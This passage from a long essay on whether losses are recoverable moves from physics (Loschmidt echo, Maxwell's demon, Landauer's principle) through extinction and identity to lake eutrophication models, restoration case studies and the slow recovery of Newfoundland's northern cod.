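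No such recovery is perfect. *Loschmidt Echo* (Goussev, Jalabert and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to a nineteenth-century dispute. Joseph Loschmidt objected to Ludwig Boltzmann's account of the second law, arguing that a gas would return to its earlier state if someone reversed the velocity of every molecule. Boltzmann answered that nobody could do this. He still seems to be right about gases because, as Balian explains, even a small error in the reversal would leave the gas looking as if it were in equilibrium.

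Physicists measure the quality of a reversal by letting a system run forward for a time t under one set of forces, H₁, and then backward for the same time under another, H₂. The measure, M(t), is the squared overlap between the final and initial quantum states. If H₂ equals H₁ exactly, M is 1. Goussev and colleagues show an example in which a particle moves among fixed obstacles and M is only 0.09, although the forward motions under H₁ and H₂ look almost identical. In real samples, H₁ and H₂ differ because of imperfect pulses and influences that the experimenter doesn't control. *Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems* (2017) adds that experimenters could often assess these influences precisely only by attempting the reversal. If that is true of a small liquid sample in a magnet, we should be cautious about claims that a larger system is or isn't reversible when nobody has tried to reverse it.

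### A limit that better tools have not moved

Maxwell imagined a being, now called Maxwell's demon, who guards a small hole between two halves of a vessel of air and lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One half would warm up and the other would cool down without any work being done. Maxwell thought that no law of physics prevented this, though he described it as "at present impossible to us". In an 1870 letter, he wrote that the second law has the same degree of truth as the claim that if you throw a tumblerful of water into the sea, you can't get the same tumblerful out again.

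If Maxwell was right, a sufficiently skilled agent could undo any dissipation without doing work, and thermodynamics would contain no terminal irreversibility. Robertson and Prunkl think he was wrong. Their evidence is that no engine has beaten the Carnot limit, even though people can now handle single molecules and have built molecular devices that reportedly act like Maxwell's demon. The Carnot limit is the largest share of heat that an engine running between a hot source and a cold one can turn into work. It equals 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures in kelvin, so an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most half. That better tools have not let us exceed this limit suggests that it doesn't depend on our skill.

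Myrvold had warned against a simpler version of this argument. Nearly all our experience of the second law comes from situations in which nobody manipulates individual molecules, so it is weak evidence about situations in which somebody does. Robertson and Prunkl's evidence at least partly avoids this weakness, but it is still a record of what people have failed to build. It would be better to derive the limit from an independent principle.

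The leading candidate is the erasure of information, because of Landauer's principle. Suppose a box contains a single molecule and a partition is slid into the middle. A demon that knows which half the molecule is in can let the molecule push the partition towards the empty half, which yields at most kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, so the demon seems to have turned heat into work with no other effect. But its memory now holds one bit of information, "left" or "right", which it must clear before reusing the memory. According to Landauer's principle, resetting one bit raises entropy by at least k ln 2, which means giving off at least kT ln 2 of heat, so the demon loses at least as much energy as it gained.

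Many physicists treat Landauer's principle as settled, but the philosophers John Earman and John Norton do not. In Myrvold's account, they argue that defences of this sort assume the second law in order to prove it, and that some proposed demons have no part that processes information. Robertson and Prunkl accept that some of the proofs cover only particular mechanisms, though they also cite a later proof by Myrvold. In 2011 Myrvold's own view was that, for a follower of Maxwell, the principle is a tautology, because dissipation is by definition the transfer of energy into motions that we don't keep track of. We can't learn from a tautology what someone might one day build. Norton rejects the principle but has offered a different argument against the demon, so whether a demon is possible does not depend on this dispute alone.

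Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, separates two claims that people often conflate as the second law. The first is that entropy does not decrease. Wallace holds that this depends on an agent's degree of control, and that an agent with finer control can violate it. The second is that no cyclic process can have as its only result the conversion of heat into work, or the movement of heat from a cold body to a hotter one. He regards this as absolute, even for an agent with perfect control. This seems the best way to divide the subject, since it allows for both Alice's membranes and the fact that no one has exceeded the Carnot limit.

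The absolute limit means that recovery uses up available energy, but it does not stop anyone from restoring a particular thing to its earlier condition. A freezer turns meltwater back into ice, but it uses electricity and warms the kitchen. The available energy it uses up is gone for everyone, and in that sense running a freezer is terminally irreversible, as are boiling a kettle and every other ordinary process. Because the limit applies to everything, it can't help us distinguish the loss of a species from the loss of a hot drink, which is the puzzle Humphrey raised.

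### Lost information

Suppose someone burns the only copy of a letter. The microscopic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so the present state of a completely isolated system determines its earlier states. In principle, the text survives in the exact arrangement of the ash, smoke and light. But a room with a window is not isolated. Some of the light from the fire escapes into space, and because nothing travels faster than light, nobody who sets out after it can catch it, whatever their resources.

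A reader of the letter needs much less than the full microscopic state. The charred sheet might still be legible, and in recent years researchers have used X-ray scans to read passages from scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised at Herculaneum in AD 79. For most of the time since the eruption, those texts looked lost to everyone. But if somebody has ground the ash to powder and scattered it, and no one remembers the contents, an agent can only guess. A letter of 2,000 characters, each of them a space or one of 26 letters, has 27²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 2,863 digits. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a bicycle lock also has to guess, but the lock opens when the guess is right. There is no such check for the missing letter, so even an agent that guessed the right text would not know it.

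### The same thing or one that does the same job

For some losses, even complete information wouldn't satisfy everyone. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) draws the second of his two readings of irreversibility, the loss of something unique, from environmental ethics. He argues that people value an endangered species in a different way from money, though not infinitely, since they will pay only a certain amount to protect it. Another of his examples is a wild river that people value for its origins and history. An artificial watercourse built in its place would not have that history.

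The watercourse might restore the river's function for fish, farmers and canoeists, but could not restore its identity as that particular river.

The definition of recoverability can express this difference through the set of acceptable end states. A skilled copyist may be able to recover a burnt Vermeer if any painting with the right appearance is acceptable, but nobody can if only the canvas Vermeer painted is acceptable, however exact the copy. A new object cannot have been part of the past event that this requirement refers to, so no law about heat or information is needed to explain the loss. The objection to the relational view is therefore correct about such losses. But they are final only because someone has judged that a copy won't do, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Most people would accept a broken vase glued together from its own pieces as the same vase, but some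 of them would reject a perfect replica.

Extinction raises both issues. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of three dire wolves, a species that died out around the end of the last ice age. Its scientists had recovered DNA from dire wolf fossils and edited a small number of the variants they found into grey wolf cells. The company defended the name by pointing to the animals' appearance, but many biologists replied that the pups were grey wolves with a few dire wolf traits.

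Further editing might bring later animals closer to the original, as far as the fossil DNA allows. It would not recover whatever dire wolves learned from one another, since no living animal can pass that on. And if a species is a line of descent, the line has ended, and editing another species cannot continue it. Buhr and colleagues were right that extinction may come to depend on motivation and technology, but only for people who would accept an animal with the right traits as a member of the species.

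A loss can be final for everyone and still matter very little. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, asks why we worry more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about filling in a local pond, when the loss of the pond might be just as irreversible. He answers that we also need a theory of what future generations will value, and we don't know which conceptions of a good life they will hold. The same uncertainty affects the choice between function and identity, because someone who decides today that an artificial reef would be an acceptable replacement is deciding for future people who may disagree.

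Death is the hardest case. American law generally counts a person as dead when circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have stopped irreversibly, but that definition doesn't specify who must be unable to restart them. A person whose heart stops may recover if there is a defibrillator nearby, but probably won't on a remote mountain path. Without circulation, however, the brain soon decays and loses the structure on which memory and character depend. After a cremation, no doctor could revive the person, however well equipped. If someone had completely recorded the structure of a dead woman's brain and could build a living copy of her from it, the copy might be able to do her job. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person, and so whether her children would have their mother back.

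### A test for terminal irreversibility

Whether a loss is terminal depends first on what counts as recovery, and in particular on whether a replacement would do. If only the original is acceptable and it no longer exists in any repairable form, the loss is terminal. Otherwise, recovery depends on information that may survive in the damaged thing itself, in a copy, in somebody's memory or elsewhere. The loss is terminal if that information is gone and guessing is hopeless, or if a physical law prevents every agent from collecting the information or acting on it.

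Once the computer has overwritten the man's deleted family photographs, the information is gone from the disk, but the loss is not terminal if his sister has copies, because a copy of a digital photograph is as good as the original. The vanished signal in Hahn's glycerine was not a terminal loss, because the information was still in the sample and no physical law prevented a second pulse. The scattered letter is a terminal loss if nobody kept a copy or remembers what it said.

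A negative result does not show that anyone will ever manage the recovery. No known law forbids reversing every molecule in a jar of gas, but nobody knows how to do it. Failing to find information also doesn't establish that it is gone. Calling a loss terminal is a claim about every possible agent, including those with tools not yet invented, so a history of failed attempts is weak support for it. Before 1950, a physicist could have cited such a history to argue that the decay of the signal in glycerine was terminal. The claim is much safer when it rests on a law that has held up as tools improved, or on good evidence that every copy has been destroyed.

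By this test, the loss of the swamp at Kisarawe is probably not terminal if the villagers would accept a restored swamp in the same place. They know where it was and what it provided, and no law of physics prevents anyone from digging out the soil.

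## How lakes recover and which controls bring back clear water

Lakes are a good place to test whether recovery depends on who does the recovering, because ecologists understand fairly well what turns a lake green and people have tried several ways of clearing one. The usual cause is phosphorus from sewage and from runoff from fertilised fields. It feeds floating algae, which cloud the water until the plants rooted on the lake bed die for lack of light. Many small animals disappear with the plants, including the water fleas that eat algae.

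A turbid lake also gets phosphorus from its own sediment. Dead algae sink, and their decay uses up the oxygen at the bottom. As *Is the Cyanobacterial Bloom Composition Shifting Due to Climate Forcing* explains, sediment without oxygen releases more phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Ecologists call this internal loading, and closing the sewage pipes does not stop it. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a new treatment plant cut external phosphorus by 80% in 1973. According to Jacqui Meyers's summary of the case for the Resilience Alliance, a research network, the water still lacked oxygen in 1981 because of phosphorus from the sediment.

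### A lake in one equation

*Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) sorts lakes into three classes by their response to a reduction in phosphorus inflow alone. A reversible lake recovers immediately and in proportion to the reduction. A hysteretic lake recovers only after an extreme, sustained reduction. An irreversible lake does not recover however large the reduction.

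Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, work with a simplified equation that produces all three classes:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, for example by outflow and settling. The last term is recycling from the sediment. It is small in clean water, rises steeply as x increases, and levels off at 1. In these units, recycling is half its maximum when x = 1.

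The lake is in a steady state when a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). The right-hand side is net removal, which is the phosphorus the lake loses minus what the sediment returns. If net removal always rises with x, each inflow a corresponds to exactly one phosphorus level x, so returning the inflow to an earlier level eventually returns the phosphorus to its earlier level too. This happens if b is greater than the maximum slope of the recycling curve. The slope is 2x/(1 + x²)², and its maximum is 3√3/8, or about 0.65, so lakes with b above 0.65 are reversible.

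With a smaller b, net removal rises, dips and then rises again as the level increases. An inflow in a certain range then corresponds to three levels: a clear state, a turbid state and a dividing level between them. A lake just above the dividing level drifts towards the turbid state, and one just below it drifts towards the clear state. In the ball-and-basin picture, the dividing level is the ridge.

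A manager can eliminate the turbid state by cutting the inflow only if the bottom of the dip is above zero, because inflow can't be negative. With no inflow, a steady state other than x = 0 requires b = x/(1 + x²), which is never greater than 0.5. So if b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake is hysteretic, and a low enough inflow clears it. If b is below 0.5, the lake is irreversible, because the sediment can keep it turbid even with no inflow.

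That class is already defined relative to someone who is trying to restore the lake and controls only the inflow. Mäler and colleagues write that only a change in b, for instance by releasing a certain type of fish, can restore such a lake. That is true for a manager who cannot remove phosphorus directly from the water, but the equation shows that removing it can also work.

### Two lakes and several managers

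The equation gives these steady states for two lakes, one hysteretic (b = 0.60) and one irreversible (b = 0.48):

| Removal rate b | Inflow a | Clear state | Dividing level | Turbid state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.095 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.19 | none | none |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 0.48 | 0.030 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 1.51 |
| 0.48 | 0.070 | none | none | 1.69 |

Suppose the farms around the first lake gradually use more fertiliser. The lake stays clear until the inflow reaches about 0.102, when the phosphorus level x is 0.41. Then the clear state vanishes and x climbs to about 1.02. A manager who can cut the inflow only to 0.095 cannot bring back clear water. That inflow would have kept the lake clear before it tipped, but now x settles at 0.94. The turbid state disappears only when the inflow drops below about 0.090, so a manager who can cut it to 0.080 can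 restore the lake.

The first manager might still succeed in other ways. If a contractor could strip phosphorus from the water until x was below 0.61, the lake would then settle at 0.28 on its own. Raising b from 0.60 to 0.61 would also work, because it would raise the return point to about 0.097, which this manager can reach.

The second lake is harder to restore because, once it has tipped, x stays at 1.33 even after the inflow stops completely. Another agent that can remove a little under half of the phosphorus can bring x below 0.75. From there the lake loses phosphorus faster than the sediment returns it, and x declines to zero. An agent with a deadline should remove more than the minimum, because the decline is about thirty times faster at x = 0.5 than at 0.74.

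If some inflow continues, the agent has to remove more phosphorus. At an inflow of 0.03, x must fall below 0.56. This lake has no clear state at inflows above about 0.062, so it becomes turbid again however much the agent removes.

Often no single manager controls the inflow. Mäler and colleagues consider two communities that share the first lake and value both farming and clean water. If they cooperated, they would choose a total inflow of 0.1, which would keep the lake clear. If each chooses for itself, they can end up with an inflow of about 0.21 and a turbid lake, and neither gains by changing its own discharge alone. Cutting the inflow to 0.1 would then not be enough to clear the lake. They would first have to cut it below 0.090, less than half the current inflow, and could return to 0.1 once the lake had cleared.

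Neither community could clear the lake alone. Even if one stopped discharging altogether, the other's share, about 0.105, would be too much for a clear state to exist. Together they can reverse the change, although the lake and its thresholds are the same whether they act jointly or alone.

Mäler and colleagues report that estimates of this model's parameters vary considerably between lakes, so a manager may not know which class a lake belongs to. Recycling in the equation also depends only on the phosphorus in the water, not on how much has accumulated in the sediment. Lecture slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe a fuller version with separate stores in soil, water and sediment. As phosphorus builds up in the sediment, the clear state becomes less resilient and the turbid state more resilient. Removing phosphorus only from the water may therefore achieve less than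 the equation predicts, and waiting may make recovery harder.

### What happened when people cut the inflow

Real lakes have mostly responded well, though slowly, to a lower inflow of phosphorus. *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2005) collected records from 35 lakes in Europe and North America, 22 of them shallow, covering 5 to 35 years after the inflow was reduced. People also removed fish from three of the lakes, but in most the reduction was the only measure.

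Average summer phosphorus fell in 76% of the shallow lakes and in all the deep ones. The water became clearer in 77% of the shallow lakes and 82% of the deep ones. Phosphorus fell from 3,500 micrograms per litre to 135 in ten years in England's Little Mere, but rose from 69 to 101 over twenty years in Florida's Lake Okeechobee.

Jeppesen and colleagues also compared the phosphorus in each lake with the amount a standard formula predicts from the inflow and how long water stays in the lake. For the first 5 to 10 years, the lakes typically held more than predicted, which is a sign of internal loading. After 10 to 15 years, they came close to the prediction, so most had apparently been slow to recover rather than trapped.

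The study had no comparison group of similar lakes whose inflow stayed high, and Jeppesen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. They think climate warming is unlikely to explain the improvement, since it tends to encourage algae. Danish lakes made up about a third of the sample, but leaving them out did not radically change the pattern.

A water authority with a twenty-year plan could restore many of these lakes despite a delay of 10 to 15 years, but a mayor who needed clear water before the next election could make the same reduction and fail.

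The phosphorus may also come from land that the people restoring the lake don't control. Around Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, farm soils have accumulated phosphorus, and erosion carries it into the water. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, Carpenter describes this kind of eutrophication as "not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management". The millennium in the title is how long recovery may take without those changes. A sewage utility can build a treatment plant, but it usually can't tell farmers how to manage their soil.

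### Lake Veluwe and the bream

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is one of the best-documented cases of a lake whose recovery followed a different path from its decline. It covers 3,050 hectares and averages 1.5 metres deep. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports on about three decades of monitoring there. The lake's meadows of stoneworts, plants that grow on the lake bed, disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only when it had fallen below 0.10.

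In 1979 the authorities cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1, and began flushing the lake in winter with cleaner water from the neighbouring polder. The algae soon declined. Chlorophyll, the green pigment ecologists use to measure algae, fell from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to about 50. But the water stayed murky because wind stirred up the sediment, as did bream, a fish that digs in it for food.

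After several severe winters, the dominant alga declined, and some years later stoneworts recolonised the shallowest areas. For a while the lake had clear water above the stoneworts and turbid water elsewhere. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishing reduced bream from about 120 kilograms per hectare to 40. Stoneworts spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter particles out of the water, returned in large numbers. By 1996 the whole lake was clear. Dredging and heavy rain clouded it in 2002, but it cleared again once the dredging finished.

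Ibelings and colleagues conclude that stirred-up sediment did more than internal loading to delay the recovery. The single equation would not have shown this, because it tracks only phosphorus. The authorities controlled the inflow, but the remaining obstacle seems to have been the bream, which fishermen controlled and presumably wanted to sell. A water authority that knew about the bream and had money to remove them might have restored clear water years earlier.

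Ibelings and colleagues recognise that this history can't establish what caused what. They had to estimate the amounts of stoneworts and mussels in the 1960s from counts of the birds that eat them, and the phosphorus concentration in 1967 from another measurement. The two thresholds, 0.20 and 0.10, don't prove hysteresis either. Plants need time to build up a supply of seeds and spores, so they might have returned at a concentration above 0.10 if it had stayed there long enough. Testing this would have required keeping the concentration at, say, 0.15 for decades.

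### Changing the fish or binding the phosphorus

Lake managers had been removing fish to clear the water, a method called biomanipulation, well before the bream declined in Lake Veluwe. Roach and young bream eat water fleas, so if managers net these fish or add pike to eat them, the water fleas multiply and eat more algae. In the ball-and-basin picture, this pushes the ball rather than reshaping the surface. Biomanipulation can clear a lake quickly, and ecologists once took its successes as evidence for alternative stable states.

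If managers clear a lake but nobody reduces its nutrients, long-term monitoring and sediment records typically show a gradual return to turbid water over 5 to 10 years. One possible explanation, based on the equation, is that the nutrient inflow is too high for a clear state to exist. Another is that the lake only ever had one stable state, and the managers held it away from that state for a time.

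*Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) uses a detailed computer model to estimate two switchpoints, the phosphorus inflow at which a lake turns turbid and the lower one at which it clears. Its advice to managers, which fits the first explanation, is to reduce nutrients if the inflow is well above the upper switchpoint. If the inflow is well between the two, managers can try to force a switch by changing the fish. The value of changing the fish therefore depends on whether somebody has already reduced the inflow.

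Jeppesen and colleagues have doubts about fish removal even then. In most of their lakes, fish populations changed considerably within 10 to 15 years without it. The total mass of fish declined in 82% of the lakes that had data, and the share of predators rose in 80%. Removing fish may also make things worse if the lake doesn't stay clear, because clearer water lets more phosphorus settle into the sediment instead of leaving through the outlet. Fish removal may still suit an agent who can't wait 15 years.

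In China, managers have added fish instead. Silver and bighead carp filter algae out of the water. They substantially reduced cyanobacteria, the group behind most toxic blooms, in 37 of 42 experiments covered by a review cited in *Eco-Environmental, Health and Socio-Economic Perspectives on Cyanobacteria and Cyanotoxins*. In Lake Donghu in Wuhan, blooms of one common type covered 87% of the area studied in 2021 and none of it in 2022, after managers had increased the stock of carp. A single year is weak evidence that the effect will last. The carp also leave smaller algae behind, so managers may count this as a recovery if they want to get rid of floating scum, but not if they want clear water.

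Managers can also bind phosphorus chemically so that algae can't use it. One product, Phoslock, is a clay containing the metal lanthanum, which binds phosphorus as the clay sinks and settles on the sediment. This treatment is more like what the agent did in the second worked case than changing the fish is, and it also acts on the phosphorus stored in the sediment. In *Pelagic niche shift by fishes following restorations of a eutrophic lake*, Berthelsen, Søndergaard and colleagues (2025) studied how fish fed in Lyngsø, Denmark, after managers combined Phoslock with the removal of 70% of the fish. Because the lake received both treatments, it would be hard to tell which of them had changed the water.

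Lyngsø covers 9.6 hectares, and Lake Veluwe is more than 300 times as large. A National Academies Press survey of over 25 restoration methods reports that cost restricts chemical treatments to small and medium-sized lakes. So a town that could afford to treat its pond with clay might not be able to afford the same treatment for a lake the size of Veluwe, even if the chemistry were identical. Changing the fish can be cheap even in a large lake, because it needs little labour or maintenance.

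### Stopping a bloom in time

Information can be as useful to a lake manager as machinery. In 2015 Michael Pace of the University of Virginia and colleagues used Peter Lake, a 2.7-hectare lake in Michigan, to test whether monitoring could give a manager enough warning to stop a bloom of algae. According to *Time scale of resilience loss*, they began adding fertiliser on 1 June, at 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, or about 80 grams a day for the whole lake. Sensors recorded the algae every five minutes in Peter Lake and in neighbouring Paul Lake, which received no fertiliser. The researchers continuously enriched a third lake for comparison.

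The warning signs arise because a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from each small disturbance. Its measurements then fluctuate more widely, and each one more closely resembles the one before. Pace and colleagues set limits in advance and stopped adding fertiliser to Peter Lake when its readings exceeded them. The University of Virginia's *Scientists develop early warning system toxic algae blooms* reports that the algae quickly declined to levels like those in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake still receiving fertiliser. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

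All three lakes had someone who could turn the fertiliser on or off, so the decision to act on a warning set Peter Lake apart. A manager without sensors could have made the same cut, but wouldn't have known when to make it.

The experiment doesn't show that acting later would have failed, because the researchers did not cut off nutrients to the third lake after its bloom to see whether it recovered. Peter Lake was also naturally poor in nutrients, so its sediment had probably stored less phosphorus than that of a lake that has received sewage for decades. And few managers can stop the flow of nutrients in a day, as these researchers could. Runoff from a farming district may take years to reduce, so a two-week warning is of little use there.

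### How common alternative states are

In 2023 a team led by Thomas Davidson of Aarhus University concluded that the idea of alternative stable states did not help to explain how shallow lakes respond to nutrients over the long term. Ecologists had for decades treated these lakes as the best example of such states. The team analysed 2,986 summer averages from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America to see how chlorophyll varied with phosphorus and nitrogen in the water.

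In data from a single year, lakes with the same nutrient levels can have very different amounts of algae. This might mean that lakes have two stable states, or only that conditions vary from year to year. Davidson's team therefore averaged each lake's measurements over up to five years. Averaging should cancel out the yearly variation, so the points should gather around a single line if lakes have one stable state and remain in two separate groups if they have two. The team confirmed this reasoning on simulated lakes with and without alternative states.

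The real lakes behaved like the simulated ones without alternative states. With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll. Davidson and Sayer also report that sediment records from three shallow lakes show decades of gradual change before the plants disappeared. Graeber, a co-author of the 2023 study, concluded in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long term, so managers have to reduce nutrients and keep them low.

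This is serious evidence against the view that most shallow lakes have two stable states, but weaker evidence that no lake does. Only 99 of the lakes had enough data for a five-year average. When the team looked only at the middle range of nutrients, where the theory predicts two states, just 27 lakes had five-year averages, and the results were less certain.

A test based on chlorophyll could also miss murkiness that persists because of stirred-up sediment. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll fell soon after phosphorus was reduced, but sediment kept the water murky for more than a decade.

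The test by Davidson's team also compares chlorophyll with the nutrients already in the water, but hysteresis in the lake equation arises between the inflow and x, the phosphorus in the water. Algae could follow x in a straight line, as the team found, even in a lake where x had two stable levels for the same inflow. The study by Jeppesen and colleagues is more relevant to the link between inflow and phosphorus because it compares lakes with a prediction based on the inflow. Most of those lakes eventually reached the predicted level, which suggests that few were trapped.

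Later work has not settled the matter. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* (2024), a study of Lake Sanabria in Spain, lists four criteria for a true critical transition: the lake shifts abruptly in response to a gradual change, a self-reinforcing process drives the shift, the lake's measurements form two groups, and the lake recovers along a different path from the one it took when it shifted (hysteresis). Lake Sanabria meets only some of these criteria so far, and testing for hysteresis would take a longer record. Davidson's team cite an earlier review in which very few of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water met strict criteria. Yet *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, still treats shallow lakes as the standard example of tipping with hysteresis.

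Part of the disagreement may come from the shape of real lakes. Plants can tolerate cloudier water where the lake is shallower, so a lake with a sloping bed tends to lose its plants gradually, starting in the deepest water. Hysteresis is then weaker and may vanish. Researchers described how the plants came back in nine of the lakes in the 2005 study. Five regained them gradually, three abruptly and one exponentially. A shallow lake with a flat bed may still behave much as the simple theory predicts.

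### If hysteresis is rare

If Davidson's team are right about nearly all lakes, the second worked case seldom happens, and an agent who strips out phosphorus once without reducing the inflow gains only a few clear years. The only lasting method would be to reduce the nutrients and wait. This would remove the most striking difference between agents, because no one could use nets or clay to permanently restore a lake that someone else had failed to restore by cutting the inflow.

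Agents would still differ in whether they could cut the nutrients entering the lake. A city can build a treatment plant, and a national government can regulate fertiliser, but a village downstream may be able to do neither. Agents would also differ in how long they could wait. A lake that needs 15 years to recover will recover too late for a fishing lodge that will go bankrupt in five, whether the obstacle is a second stable state or a slow release of phosphorus from the sediment.

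A manager responsible for one lake also can't rely on the average. *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2017) warns that statistical models fitted to past data tend to underestimate the chance of regime shifts, and that managers should not use them to conclude that reversal will be easy. The warning is a reason to keep the inflow low in a lake whose class nobody knows, especially if its managers have no other control to fall back on, but it doesn't rebut the evidence from 902 lakes.

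The dispute over hysteresis matters less than one might expect to whether reversibility belongs to the lake or to its relation with an agent. Whether or not a lake has a second stable state, one can state what it needs to recover without saying who would do the work: an inflow below a certain level, sometimes the removal of a certain amount of phosphorus or fish, and a number of years. The system view can therefore describe lakes well, provided that the description includes every control and not only the inflow. Simply calling the lake with b = 0.48 irreversible would be wrong for anyone able to remove enough of its phosphorus and keep the inflow low.

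## Why some collapsed fisheries recover and others do not

Many collapsed fish stocks, meaning populations that managers treat as one unit, have stayed small for decades, even though a stock seems easier to restore than a lake. People don't have to dredge anything or build a treatment plant. They only have to stop catching the fish for a while, and the survivors should breed. In some of these cases people kept fishing, and in others they stopped but the fish did not come back. The two failures look alike on a graph of stock size, but only the first clearly depends on who is in charge.

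### Northern cod from 1968 to 2026

The northern cod stock lives off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Most of the boats then belonged to foreign fleets. The stock shrank until the late 1970s. In 1977 Canada extended its control of fisheries to 200 nautical miles from shore, and the stock grew again in the 1980s. The yearly quota was about 240,000 tonnes in the late 1980s, according to The Conversation's *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on northern cod fishing*. The stock then collapsed within a few years. The government closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, initially for two years, but the stock kept shrinking until 1995 and the closure lasted 32 years.

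The closure was never complete. Small inshore fisheries continued in most years, and recreational fishers took about 1,900 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2019. The stock stayed small through the 1990s and then grew, especially between 2010 and 2016.

In June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) ended the moratorium with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, most of it for inshore boats. The moratorium had already allowed 13,000 tonnes in 2023, so the increase was only 5,000 tonnes. The quota then rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Reported catches rose from 13,083 tonnes in 2023 to 28,245 in 2025.

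The extent of the stock's recovery is less certain than these quotas suggest. The 2026 assessment differs sharply from the one a year earlier, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025). The table gives both assessments' estimates of spawning biomass, the total weight of mature fish.

| Year | 2025 assessment (tonnes) | 2026 assessment (tonnes) |
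|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 541,000 | 284,000 |
| 2023 | 496,000 | 291,000 |
| 2024 | 444,000 | 338,000 |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 449,000 |
| 2026 | – | 542,000 |

The earlier figures showed that the stock had stopped growing, while the later ones showed it nearly doubling in four years from a much lower starting point. Much of the difference seems to come from data on fish that scientists tag and release. When catches rose, fishers did not return more tags, so the model estimated that they were catching a smaller share of the stock. In 2026 the department left out all tagging data since 2020, though it does not yet know why so few tags came back. Its trawl survey also has no data for 2021 or 2022.

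The department judged in 2026 that the stock had a 70% probability of being in the "healthy zone". It bases its zones on B<sub>MSY</sub>, the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. A stock is critical below 40% of B<sub>MSY</sub> and healthy above 80%. The conservation group Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* that the label improved mainly because the department changed its benchmarks. The figures partly support this. The upper limit of the critical zone implied by the two assessments fell from about 259,000 tonnes to 238,000, and the department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve by more than its biomass alone would justify. Still, the 2026 assessment by itself shows 21% more spawning fish than a year earlier and puts the stock at about 91% of B<sub>MSY</sub>. Someone who compares the stock with that of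 the 1960s would be less impressed, because in 1968 boats landed a greater weight of cod than all the mature fish in the stock today.

### Explanations for the slow recovery

Fishing has continued, but since 2004 it has killed far fewer cod than other causes have. Fisheries scientists measure deaths with a rate that compounds through the year. For cod aged five and over, the natural rate peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, which would leave about 8 of every 100 fish alive after a year even without fishing. Since 1995 it has averaged 0.47, which would leave about 63. The fishing rate has stayed below 0.05 since 2004, which means boats take at most 5 of every 100 fish a year. These estimates come from a model that could count unreported catches as natural deaths, although it is designed to allow for incomplete reporting.

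In 2025 Fisheries and Oceans Canada also estimated that the stock had a 59% chance of shrinking by 2028 under a complete closure, compared with 65% under the catch then authorised. A year later, with the revised model and more prey in the water, the department put the chance of decline by 2029 at 21% without fishing and 36% with the catch authorised for 2025, which was twice the earlier level. At 64,301 tonnes, the scenario closest to the new quota, the chance was 44%. Fishing may therefore explain little of the past delay but still matter a good deal from now on.

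Hunger better explains the delay. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its earlier numbers. Cod have died faster when capelin were relatively scarce, and the department attributes most natural deaths since 2010 to this. The attribution comes from a model that assumes a link between capelin and cod deaths, so it is not independent evidence for one. But the cod stock did grow after capelin levels in 2024 and 2025 approached their highest since the collapse.

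Many fishers blame seals, but the department's 2025 assessment found that harp seals were probably not a major influence on the stock, and noted that research continued. A related explanation is that the food web has changed. When a large predator disappears, the smaller fish it ate may multiply and then compete with its young or eat them. Off Newfoundland, however, the most important prey species collapsed too. Predatory fish, including larger cod, seem to eat about as much cod as before the collapse even though there are fewer of these predators, which again suggests that they lack other food.

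The effect of temperature on recovery varies by place. The Newfoundland ecosystem collapsed during a period of extreme cold, and warmer water since about 2020 has favoured its fish. In the North Sea, warming has probably hindered cod recovery.

Cod stocks might also show hysteresis, as some lakes seem to. Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, studied 19 collapsed Atlantic cod stocks, of which 2 had fully recovered, 6 were recovering and 11 were still depleted. They fitted a model in which fishing moves the stock up or down, and sea temperature determines whether the stock changes smoothly or jumps between two states. The model passed their checks for 16 stocks and generally fitted better than simpler models.

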